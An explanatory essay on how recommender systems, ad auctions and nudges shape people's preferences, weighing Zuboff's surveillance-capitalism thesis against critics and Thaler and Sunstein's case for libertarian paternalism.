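# Algorithmic shaping of human preferences and self-determination

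## What it means for an algorithm to shape a preference

An automated system shapes people's preferences when it influences what they want by selecting what they see, setting what happens if they do nothing, or answering their questions. Social media feeds are the best-known case. Others include film and shopping recommendations, targeted advertising and chatbots. Employers and governments get similar effects with much simpler tools, such as a form with one box already ticked. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff holds that the commercial form of this influence takes away people's power to decide their own future, while the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that steering people can respect their freedom if every option stays open. Both positions concern self-determination, or autonomy, which means directing one's life by wants and reasons that are one's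 own.

### Doing, believing and wanting

A preference is a person's ranking of options. People may not always pick the option they rank highest, so a system can change what they do without changing their preferences. Suppose a video site switches on autoplay, and a viewer who planned to watch one episode watches two. Before she started, she preferred one episode and an early night to two episodes, and she still had that preference the next morning.

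New beliefs can also change behaviour without changing preferences. When a navigation app reports a crash on the motorway, a driver might take the coast road instead, but he still wants to get home quickly.

A preference shift is a change in how a person ranks their options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions a casual listener whom a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns into an obsessed fan. A rough test for such a shift is whether the new behavior continues once the influence is removed. The fan still looks for the band when recommendations are off. By contrast, a viewer kept up by autoplay goes to bed when it is turned off, and a driver who left the motorway because of an app's mistaken traffic report returns once the app corrects it, which suggests that their preferences had not changed.

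Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press notice for a paper in *Nature*, describes research with nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. Turning on the algorithmic "For You" feed seemed to move their political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed, so it was more than a passing change in what they clicked. But a political opinion is partly a belief about how things are and partly a preference about how they should be, and the two are easy to confuse in a questionnaire.

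### Wants about wants, and what a click reveals

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Wanting another video is a first-order preference, while wanting not to want another hour of videos is a second-order one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this distinction famous, and *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies it to feeds. Frankfurt's standard example is the unwilling addict, who craves the drug and wishes he did not. Brown adds a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that want and would rather be a painter.

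Clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of either kind. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from their actions. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown lists six explanations for why a user might skip one video and stop on the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught her eye although she likes it no better than the one she skipped. She may think it a waste of time and prefer the skipped kind, or think both a waste and prefer something else. She may have been hate-watching. Or she may have stopped scrolling because her spouse started talking to her, in which case the twelve seconds reflect no preference about videos. The log entry is identical in all six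 cases, so a system that treats it as evidence that she wants more such videos will be right only in the first.

Some behaviour is quite good evidence of second-order preferences, so Brown goes a little too far in concluding that recommenders built on behavioural data cannot track them. He cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although participants were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Setting a limit is itself behaviour that reveals a second-order preference, so the problem lies with the particular kinds of behaviour that platforms count most.

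*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. The paper's model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. The forward-looking self still wants more after each item with probability *q*, and gets no value from further items once it has had enough. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) after she has had enough.

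In an invented example, *q* is 0.9, so she wants ten items, and each is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for whatever else she could do with the time. If *p* is 0.5, she watches 11 items. She gains 0.5 on each of the ten she wants and loses 1 on the surplus item, for a net benefit of 4. If the platform adds autoplay and *p* rises to 0.8, she watches 14 items and her net benefit is only 1. Engagement (measured activity such as clicks, shares and viewing time) has risen by more than a quarter, while her benefit has fallen by three-quarters. At *p* = 0.9 a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting, and if she can foresee that, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey".

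Their platform tries to make users happy, not to exploit them, but it fails because it assumes that what users do is what they prefer. They do not hold that all engagement is bad. For example, a host can safely refill the salad when guests finish it. They assume, but do not prove, that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a question for theories of autonomy.

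In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological one and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the order of their engagement-based feeds.

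A survey answer is better evidence of what someone endorses than a click is, but the question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people form their preferences on the spot. In one classic result, people view a medical treatment more favorably when a description gives its survival rate than when it gives the equivalent death rate.

### How a recommender picks what comes next

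A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items a user sees. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a typical four-stage design from company posts, papers by platform staff and leaked documents.

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower position. Candidate selection then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Speed matters more than accuracy at this stage, so the platform either takes recent posts from accounts the user follows or runs a smaller version of its main model that needs less computing power. In the ranking stage, the main model scores every candidate. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to stop one author or news story from filling the screen. The Knight-Georgetown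 Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that this variety often serves engagement too, because a monotonous feed can keep people engaged in the short term but lose them over a few months.

Ranking is where the prediction of behaviour does most of its work. Machine-learning models, which engineers train on records of past activity, estimate the probability that this user will like, comment on or share this post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Take weights of 1 for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, which appear in a simplified formula that Brown reproduces from Thorburn and colleagues, and two imaginary posts:

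| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36 |
| A stranger's insult to the user's party | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. If all three weights were 1, the photograph would rank first, with a score of 0.23 against 0.18 for the insult. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on the weights. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) stresses that people working in teams choose those weights.

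X has published the code for a real feed of this type. According to its documentation, X (2026), a post's final score is the sum, over many possible actions, of each action's predicted probability times its weight. Actions such as muting or reporting have negative weights. The trade outlet Social Media Today listed the weights in the version that X released in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Many readers had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A viewer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, slightly more than a 40 per cent chance of a like would add. The weights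 also change between releases, and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the early December release, puts a like at 0.708.

The weight on replies has had visible effects. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and compared them with the values those users said they held. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the clash showed up there because people reply to posts that anger them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more such posts. He said X had since raised the weight on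 predicted replies to friends, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

No large platform ranks by engagement alone. The scores that Thorburn and colleagues describe include penalties for likely clickbait and low-quality news, and a group that includes Instagram policy staff writes in Lawfare that platforms also use survey responses. But the scores still consist mainly of predicted reactions, and they reflect a user's second-order preferences only to the extent that a button or survey records them.

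### Why better prediction earns money

A separate recommender picks the advertisements, and it too can work in stages: Cai, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *TwERC*, describe a light model at Twitter that gathers candidate ads for a heavier one to rank. What differs is that advertisers bid. In a simplified auction where an advertiser pays its bid only if the user clicks, the expected income from showing an ad once is the bid times the predicted click rate:

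- Running shoes: $2.00 × 1% = 2 cents
- A mobile game: $0.50 × 6% = 3 cents

The platform shows the game. A cruder model that predicted 3 per cent for both ads would have put the shoes first, with expected earnings of 6 cents per showing against 1.5 for the game, but the platform would have earned 2 cents instead of 3. Over a billion showings, that difference comes to $10 million. Real auctions have more complicated pricing, but they create the same incentive to collect data that make the forecast more accurate. Zuboff builds her theory on the trade in such forecasts.

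### Three cases

Automatic pension enrolment is the textbook example of a nudge. An employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, so a worker who never gets round to the form starts saving, which she would not have done if she had to opt in. Everyone gets the same default, so the employer needs no predictions or personal data, and the worker can leave whenever she likes. The default affects her behaviour even if it does not affect her preferences.

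In the bedtime case, a woman has decided to be asleep by eleven. Her video feed plays clips automatically and ranks first whatever she is most likely to keep watching. At half past twelve she is still watching. Nobody forced her to, and each clip did appeal to her for a moment. In the morning she is as committed to the bedtime as before, so her second-order preference is unchanged, even though she didn't act on it.

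In the changed-taste case, a feed or an assistant influences someone over a year in which she goes, for example, from having no interest in politics to being a committed activist, and she is glad of the change. Ordinary psychology makes this plausible. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people come to value an option more because they have chosen it, most of all when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A feed that keeps offering her choices among things she barely knows could therefore help create the tastes it appears to serve.

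Such a change may be welcome. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. He compares her with an imagined woman, Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and pulls away from her family, but the system may have chosen the content based only on her location. She might endorse her new life as sincerely as House does, even though she reached it through a mistake.

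Which of these influences, if any, takes away a person's self-determination, and why? A predictable effect on behaviour cannot be enough, because then every default would take it away, including one under which staff save nothing until they fill in a form. The person's later approval cannot settle the question by itself either, because an influence thorough enough to change her tastes may also have changed the standards she uses to judge it.

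## Zuboff's account of behavioural surplus

A platform that predicts clicks more accurately earns more from the same advertising space. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks this incentive has produced a new kind of capitalism. She introduced the idea in newspaper articles from 2013 and developed it in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She traces its development from Google's use of data it had once treated as waste to companies making money by changing what people do.

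### From waste data to a market in forecasts

Besides the words people typed, Google's early search logs recorded the pattern of each user's searches, how long they stayed on a page, what they clicked and where they were. The company stored these logs carelessly until its engineers realised they could use them to improve the search engine. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the fourth result, the engine can move that result up. Zuboff calls this loop the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle". Users supplied data without meaning to, and Google used all of the data's value to give them better results, which left nothing to sell.

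Then the dot-com boom collapsed, and by 2001 Google's investors wanted revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their ads would appear beside. Google began using its logs to work out which ads a user was likely to click. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* describes Google's 2003 patent filing, "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising", which Zuboff treats as a founding document. She calls the data that made this targeting possible behavioural surplus, meaning behavioural data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

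Those figures don't show how much of the growth came from the surplus. Search was becoming more popular, and Google was also changing how it sold advertising. Its former chief executive Eric Schmidt gave much of the credit to the automated auctions that the economist Hal Varian helped to develop. The concept is also imprecise, because the same record can be surplus in one use and not in another. The click on the fourth "jaguar" result, for example, improves the search engine and helps to predict whether the user will respond to a car advertisement.

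Google's software turns the surplus into what Zuboff calls prediction products, which are forecasts of behaviour sold to business customers. She calls the places where firms trade them "behavioural futures markets". In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, she describes users as the source of the raw material and the businesses that trade in future behaviour as the real customers. She rejects the popular saying that users are the product.

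"Selling predictions" is partly a figure of speech. A shoe shop that wins an advertising auction gets to show an ad to a particular person, but it doesn't receive a forecast.

Better forecasts need more data. In Zuboff's account, companies first competed for volume and later for variety, so they began collecting data from cars, homes and bodies as well as browsers, and sought more intimate data about people's moods, voices and personalities. By 2018 Amazon had deals with builders to install its voice assistant, Alexa, in the ceilings of new houses. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, a Guardian interview with Naughton (2019), Zuboff said that asking such companies for privacy is like asking Henry Ford to build each Model T by hand.

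### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff argues that companies eventually found they could predict people's behaviour most reliably by shaping it, rather than just watching them more closely. She describes three ways of doing this.

*Tuning* means adjusting the cues around a person at the moment they are most likely to work. Zuboff's example is a "buy" button that appears on a runner's phone just as endorphins rise at the end of a run. She counts nudging as a form of tuning. A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, changes behaviour predictably without removing options or changing their cost much. They want nudges to benefit the person nudged, but Zuboff objects that companies use the same techniques to benefit themselves.

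*Herding* means controlling someone's surroundings to remove alternatives and make one course of action much more likely. The clearest case is a car whose engine an insurer can shut down remotely when a payment is late. Zuboff's best-known case is Pokémon Go, a mobile game in which players walk around real streets to catch virtual creatures. Niantic, the company behind the game, began inside Google. *Surveil and Predict* (Broca, 2019) explains that McDonald's and Starbucks signed contracts with Niantic to bring players to their branches. Businesses paid for each visit, just as Google's advertisers pay for each click.

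*Conditioning* means rewarding some actions and penalising others until the behaviour becomes habitual, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did with laboratory animals. A car insurer can track how a customer brakes and corners, then adjust the premium to match. One software engineer told Zuboff that his company sorts behaviour into good and bad and designs "data pellets" to encourage the good.

These techniques leave people with very different amounts of freedom. The runner can ignore the button, but the driver can't start the car. Pokémon Go seems closer to the button, since a player who doesn't want to enter McDonald's can walk past it and lose only a few points. Broca describes the technique as nudging, and the game hardly counts as herding if herding means closing off alternatives. It is, however, a very clear example of a company earning money for each person it brings to a particular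 place.

### Power over behaviour

Zuboff uses the term *instrumentarian* for the resulting power to monitor, predict and modify people's behaviour through networked devices, for the profit of whoever controls the devices. She chose a new word because she thought comparisons with Big Brother were misleading. Totalitarian governments use violence and want people to believe in them. A company paid to send customers to a café wants them to walk through the door, but has no reason to care what they believe or why they came, an attitude Zuboff calls "radical indifference".

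So Zuboff's theory is mainly about what people do. It fits the bedtime case, since the platform gains from the woman's viewing whether or not she wants to want it. It explains less about the changed-taste case. A company indifferent to people's inner lives might still change their preferences, but only as a by-product.

In Zuboff's view, people stand to lose the *right to the future tense*, which is the right to imagine a future, commit to it and act to bring it about without someone else arranging a different one for their own gain. She regards the capacity this right protects as the core of free will, and she draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about how promises give people some hold on an uncertain future. Deciding to be asleep by eleven is a small promise of this kind. A good novel can keep someone up later without violating their rights, but Zuboff objects to companies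 that profit when such promises fail and design their products accordingly.

Set out step by step, her argument runs as follows:

1. Firms profit by selling predictions of what people will do.
2. The surest prediction is of behaviour that the firm has itself caused.
3. Competition therefore drives firms from predicting behaviour to modifying it.
4. Modification works by escaping people's awareness.
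5. Self-determination needs awareness and the power to commit oneself to a future.

If all five premises are true, these firms undermine self-determination in the normal course of business, even if no one breaks the rules or wishes users harm. In the interview with Naughton, Zuboff said that companies design these processes to bypass awareness and so "eliminate any possibility of self-determination". Whether that follows depends on the philosophical question of what manipulation and autonomy are. Premises 1 to 3, however, are claims about business that can be tested with evidence about business.

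### Do the predictions work?

Some of Zuboff's critics share her alarm about the big technology companies but think she overestimates how well their products persuade people. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner, published a book-length reply to her in 2020. In an interview for CJR's *How can we fight surveillance capitalism?* (2020), he said that everyone who had claimed to build a system of lasting persuasion "was either kidding themselves or the rest of us". He pointed out that even Facebook's famous voting-prompt experiment had an effect of less than 0.5 per cent.

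Tim Hwang, who once worked on AI policy at Google, makes a financial version of this objection in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). He compares online advertising to the mortgage securities market before the 2008 crash. Automated systems trade enormous volumes of something that buyers can't easily inspect. Many ads appear where nobody sees them, and some clicks come from software. He argues that advertisers are paying for attention worth much less than they think.

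Experiments give him some support. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, describes tests in which eBay stopped buying search ads. On two search engines, eBay dropped the ads that appeared when people searched for its name, and 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through unpaid results. It also stopped buying its other search ads on Google in about 30 per cent of American regions, and sales there barely changed. The economists estimated that eBay had been losing 63 cents on every dollar it spent, though the margin of error was wide.

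Most advertisers don't know whether they are in eBay's position. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). Purchases vary so much from person to person that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an interval that wide may be unable to tell a campaign that lost half its money from one that made a 50 per cent profit.

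None of this refutes premise 1, which says that the *sellers* of predictions make a profit, because they can do so even if the buyers don't get their money's worth. The premise depends on buyers paying more when a platform knows more about the user, and they do, although estimates of how much more differ widely. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting earned 52 per cent less than ads shown to comparable users who had not. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, studied the websites of one large media company and estimated that a tracking cookie raised revenue by only about 4 per cent.

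Zuboff also has a good reply to doubts about whether the ads work. eBay's ads did little on average because most of the money went on people who already shopped there often, but they did affect people who were new to the site or seldom used it. A weak average can therefore hide a real influence on some people. Similarly, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that a technique that works on only 5 per cent of customers has still led those customers to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done.

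The evidence rules out the more dramatic reading of Zuboff's theory. Broca complains that she takes the industry's promises at face value, such as the claim that these companies know more about people than people know about themselves. Start-ups have an incentive to say such things to investors. If the claims were true, so many advertisers would probably not struggle to find any effect on sales.

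### Predicting a visit and causing one

According to premise 2, the surest prediction is of behaviour one has caused. This is plainly true of the car, since an insurer that switches off the engine can be certain that the customer won't drive to work. It is much less clear for advertising because, as eBay's experience suggests, the easiest people to predict are often those who have already made up their minds. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is almost certain to visit eBay, so a platform can predict that click with great confidence even though its ad does nothing to cause it.

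Influence can even make individuals *harder* to predict. Suppose that 100,000 players of a game pass a café in a month and that 1 per cent of them would go in anyway. The café pays the game company 50 cents per visit. (The numbers are invented.) The company then places a rare creature inside, and the share who go in rises to 3 per cent:

| | Without the creature | With the creature |
|---|---|---|
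| Visits | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Company's income | $500 | $1,500 |
| Error rate of always guessing "won't go in" | 1% | 3% |

The company has tripled its income while its customers have become slightly less predictable. It changed their behaviour because the café pays it for visits, not to make its predictions more certain.

I would be a mistake to conclude that Zuboff's argument fails here.

However, premise 2 needs to be reworded as "a firm that earns money each time people act has a reason to make them act more often." This version fits both cost-per-click and cost-per-visit pricing, and it still leads towards premise 3.

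The reworded premise supports a weaker incentive than Zuboff's. The café can count its visitors but can't easily tell which of them would have come anyway, so the game company can collect 50 cents for a regular customer it did nothing to attract. Where buyers can't measure influence, a seller may find it cheaper to target people who are already persuaded and take the credit than to persuade anyone new.

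### Competition, monopoly or ordinary capitalism

Zuboff's direct evidence for premise 3 comes largely from interviews with data scientists and software engineers between 2012 and 2015. One told her that his company's goal was to change people's behaviour "at scale". The Nation repeats another developer's idea for a chair that shakes when its owner has been sitting too long. Such remarks are poor evidence that the products work, for the reason Broca gives, but they are better evidence of what companies are trying to build. Premise 3 is about what competition pushes companies to do.

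The design of recommender systems supports Zuboff's account more firmly than the interviews do. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies already modifies the behaviour it predicts, because the user will reply more often than if the posts were in another order. Choosing what to show based on a forecast changes what the user does next, so no executive has to decide to start modifying behaviour.

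The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019) does not think this amounts to a new form of capitalism. *Capitalism's New Clothes*, his long review for The Baffler, argues that Zuboff's book emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. He traces her critique to the hopes she once had for a digital economy that would serve individual consumers. He also finds her explanation close to circular: firms extract data because surveillance capitalism requires them to, and we know that it requires this because they do it. In his view, she does not seriously test the rival explanation that firms are simply pursuing profit and market power, as they always have. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, a New Left Review essay, likewise objects that she blames one bad business model. Broca notes that Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, was already describing in 1928 how outside influences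 could control consumers' thoughts without their knowledge.

A subscription video service may sell no predictions to anyone, yet it has a reason to switch on autoplay if subscribers who watch more are less likely to cancel. This example of behaviour modification without behavioural surplus supports Morozov's argument.

Zuboff answers that older firms depended on the public in ways that newer ones don't. Ford needed people as workers and as buyers, and she takes his five-dollar day as a symbol of that mutual need. An advertising platform's paying customers are other businesses. Her answer is only partly convincing, since a platform with no users has nothing to sell, and people who regret their visits may stop coming. A better reply is that her argument about self-determination doesn't depend on capitalism having entered a new era. If the ordinary pursuit of profit is enough to make companies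 modify people's behaviour, then premise 3 applies to more companies than she thought, and Morozov's objection implies a bigger problem than the one she described.

Doctorow challenges Zuboff's account more directly. In a thread that Boing Boing (2020) reprinted, he blames monopoly for the control that technology companies have over people's lives. He argues that these companies can decide which apps a phone will run, dominate search results and keep people's friendships inside a network that is painful to leave, so they don't need psychological tricks. He would break them up and make them open their services to competitors.

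He and Zuboff therefore disagree about what competition does. She thinks it drives companies to modify people's behaviour, so ten small platforms competing for the same advertisers might behave worse than one large one. He thinks it would protect people, because they could leave a service that treated them badly. Both could be right about different markets, depending largely on whether companies compete to please users or advertisers, and on whether users can tell what a company is doing to them.

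One study that Zuboff cites suggests that monopoly is only part of the explanation. Sarah Blenner and colleagues (2016) examined 211 Android apps for people with diabetes, a market with many small suppliers. Most of the apps had no privacy policy. Among the apps analysed closely, 76 per cent of those without a policy and 79 per cent of those with one shared sensitive information with third parties. Patients could choose from many apps, but this did little to protect them. Doctorow could fairly reply that much of the market for such data depends on a few giant advertising companies. The study also examines how data is collected, not how behaviour is modified.

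Zuboff and Doctorow disagree less about lock-in than they seem to. Zuboff says that people put up with surveillance because they depend on these services for work and social life. A company that removes the alternatives is herding, in her sense, whether or not it is good at persuasion. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a middle position in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), holding that surveillance and monopoly are both to blame.

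### Zuboff's argument since 2019

Zuboff has since made her claims broader and her remedy more drastic. *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) describes a contest between two institutional orders that only one can win. She traces later harms to the original decision to turn human behaviour into a commodity. If that is right, rules that deal with one harm at a time will leave the cause in place. She thinks democracies still have the authority to abolish the practice, and that nobody else does.

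In December 2025 Zuboff told El País that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". This description fits AI companies that train their models on records of what people have written and done, or that use conversations to target advertising. But premise 1 is about selling predictions of behaviour, and a company that charges a subscription for a chatbot is selling the chatbot. It may have other reasons to influence its users, such as keeping them subscribed, but these are closer to the ordinary commercial motives that Morozov describes than to a market in behavioural futures.

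Zuboff (2026) goes further in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, a July essay in El País. She holds a group of corporate leaders responsible for a worldwide collapse of democracy and calls for their business practices to be abolished, as child labour and slavery were. The headline's term for them is "totalitarians-for-profit", although in 2019 Zuboff had warned that the comparison with totalitarianism made the new power harder to understand and resist.

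The evidence about advertising also does not support Zuboff's comparison with slavery. It shows that companies have a motive to change behaviour and sometimes succeed, but not that they brought down democracies. Establishing that would require evidence about how much feeds change political attitudes and conduct, and about what else was changing at the same time.

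## Choice architecture and the case for nudging

Zuboff lists nudging among the techniques companies use to take away people's control over their futures. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, think it can improve people's lives while leaving them free to choose. They developed their case before social media feeds existed, using examples such as pension forms and cafeteria counters, and it is still strongest in those settings.

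### Nudges, sludge and libertarian paternalism

*Choice architecture* is the setting in which people choose, including the order and wording of the options and what happens if they do nothing. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without ruling out an option or significantly altering anyone's economic incentives. Dung (2025) treats this definition as canonical in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and gives examples such as reminders to book a dental check-up and healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. A tax on cake changes the price and a ban removes the option, so neither is a nudge.

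The definition doesn't require a nudge to benefit anyone. Autoplay qualifies because it reliably makes people watch more and they can easily switch it off. Thaler and Sunstein can therefore agree with Zuboff that companies nudge people for profit. They defend a narrower idea, *libertarian paternalism*. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) calls a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make those people better off, and also libertarian if they can easily opt out. In *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein later called many of their proposals a kind of "one-click paternalism". He had in mind things like a phone setting that the owner can change with a click.

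*Sludge*, a term that gets its own chapter in the final edition of *Nudge* (2021), is friction that makes it harder for people to get what would benefit them. A gym that lets customers join online but makes them cancel in person is using sludge. Customers are still free to leave, which shows that keeping every option open is a matter of degree. Sunstein and Thaler acknowledged this in 2003. They wrote that a seat-belt law with a large fine is not libertarian, but comes closer to being so as the expected fine approaches zero. They also raised the possibility of requiring a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before a worker could leave a pension plan. In a gym contract, the same delay would look much like sludge, so the label depends partly on whose interests the friction serves.

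### How a default works

Most American workplace pension plans used to enrol new employees only if they filled in a form. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, report that the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when it became automatic. If the change drove nobody away, about 49 of every 100 new workers would have joined under either rule and 14 would have stayed out under either. For the remaining 37, the outcome depended on which rule the employer chose.

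The default also affected how much employees saved. The plan set contributions at 3 per cent of pay, a rate that fewer than 1 per cent of earlier recruits had chosen. Under automatic enrolment, most employees kept it.

Sunstein and Thaler offer several explanations for why people keep defaults. One is inertia. People lose forms and put things off, and even a trivial task stops many of them. Another is implied advice, because a worker who knows little about pensions may take the default as a sign of what sensible people do. A third is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once it has been given to them. In one experiment, law students said they would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two extra weeks of holiday, but they wanted a median of $13,000 to waive those weeks when the law granted them from the start.

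Which explanation is right matters a good deal for self-determination, though it hardly matters for Thaler and Sunstein's purposes. Inertia changes what a worker does without changing her preferences. Implied advice changes her beliefs, and it may mislead her if the employer picked 3 per cent only because it was cheap. The endowment effect comes closest to changing preferences, since the students seem to have valued the same two weeks more highly once the weeks were theirs. The enrolment figures alone can't separate these effects.

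Public authorities set defaults too. New Jersey's default car insurance policy was cheap and lacked a full right to sue, which drivers could pay more to add. Pennsylvania's default was an expensive policy that included the right, which drivers could give up. About 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, compared with 75 per cent in Pennsylvania. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that the two populations had systematically different preferences.

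### Is steering unavoidable?

The director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the dishes that she thinks will do them most good. She could arrange the food at random, or so as to make everyone as fat as possible. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. Their general argument rests on four premises:

1. Somebody has to arrange the options in one way or another.
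2. The arrangement affects what some people choose.
3. An arrangement that people can easily depart from takes no option away.
4. Among such arrangements, one that is likely to leave people better off is preferable to one that isn't.

It follows that an institution can choose the helpful arrangement at no cost to anyone's freedom.

An employer might try to get around the first premise by making every recruit tick "yes" or "no". Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is another arrangement with its own effects, because forced choice produces more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment. It also overrides the wishes of people who would rather not decide.

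Critics object that although something will always influence people's choices, it doesn't follow that someone must steer them on purpose. A cafeteria director, for example, could put the soup first because the socket for the soup kettle is there. An essay on Cato Unbound, a libertarian debate site, accuses the "new paternalists" of using a framing trick of their own when they present paternalism as inevitable. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a similar point in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010).

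The objection is right that the 2003 argument shifts between two senses of "paternalism". Sunstein and Thaler define paternalism by its aim of making the chooser better off, but when they call it inevitable, they mean only that institutions affect what people choose. The first two premises establish that institutions have these effects, but not that they have that aim.

Sunstein and Thaler's best reply is that once the director has noticed that order matters, leaving the soup by the socket is also a decision with foreseeable results. The obvious neutral policy would be to give customers what they would have chosen on their own, which Sunstein and Thaler say anti-paternalists should favour. But if customers' choices depend on the order of the dishes, there may be no such choice, in which case the director could not use the policy to decide how to arrange them.

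This defence works where people have no firm preferences and the director has to settle on some order anyway. It doesn't cover everything that Thaler and Sunstein recommend. They also discuss moving the desserts to a separate location, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, and Save More Tomorrow, Thaler's scheme in which workers agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try the scheme, those who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent of pay to 11.6 per cent in a little over two years. Nobody has to adopt either measure, so each needs a defence of its own. Save More Tomorrow has a good one, because workers sign up for it. The only defence of the separate dessert counter is that diners can easily walk over to it.

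The Cato Unbound essay also warns of a slippery slope from automatic enrolment to compulsory saving with no way out, and compares it with smoking bans that began on aeroplanes and spread to bars. Sunstein and Thaler answer that the right to opt out reduces this risk. But that right protects people only while it exists, and the essay's concern is that legislators will one day remove it.

The argument's early premises apply easily to a social media feed, since some order of posts is unavoidable and the order affects what people read. But under the fourth premise, the order should be the one that is best for the reader, so the argument doesn't support a company that picks the order for advertising income.

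### Better off by whose judgement?

To apply the fourth premise, a planner needs to know what makes people better off. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure this as objectively as possible. They counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. *Nudge* uses a friendlier standard, that people should end up better off "as judged by themselves".

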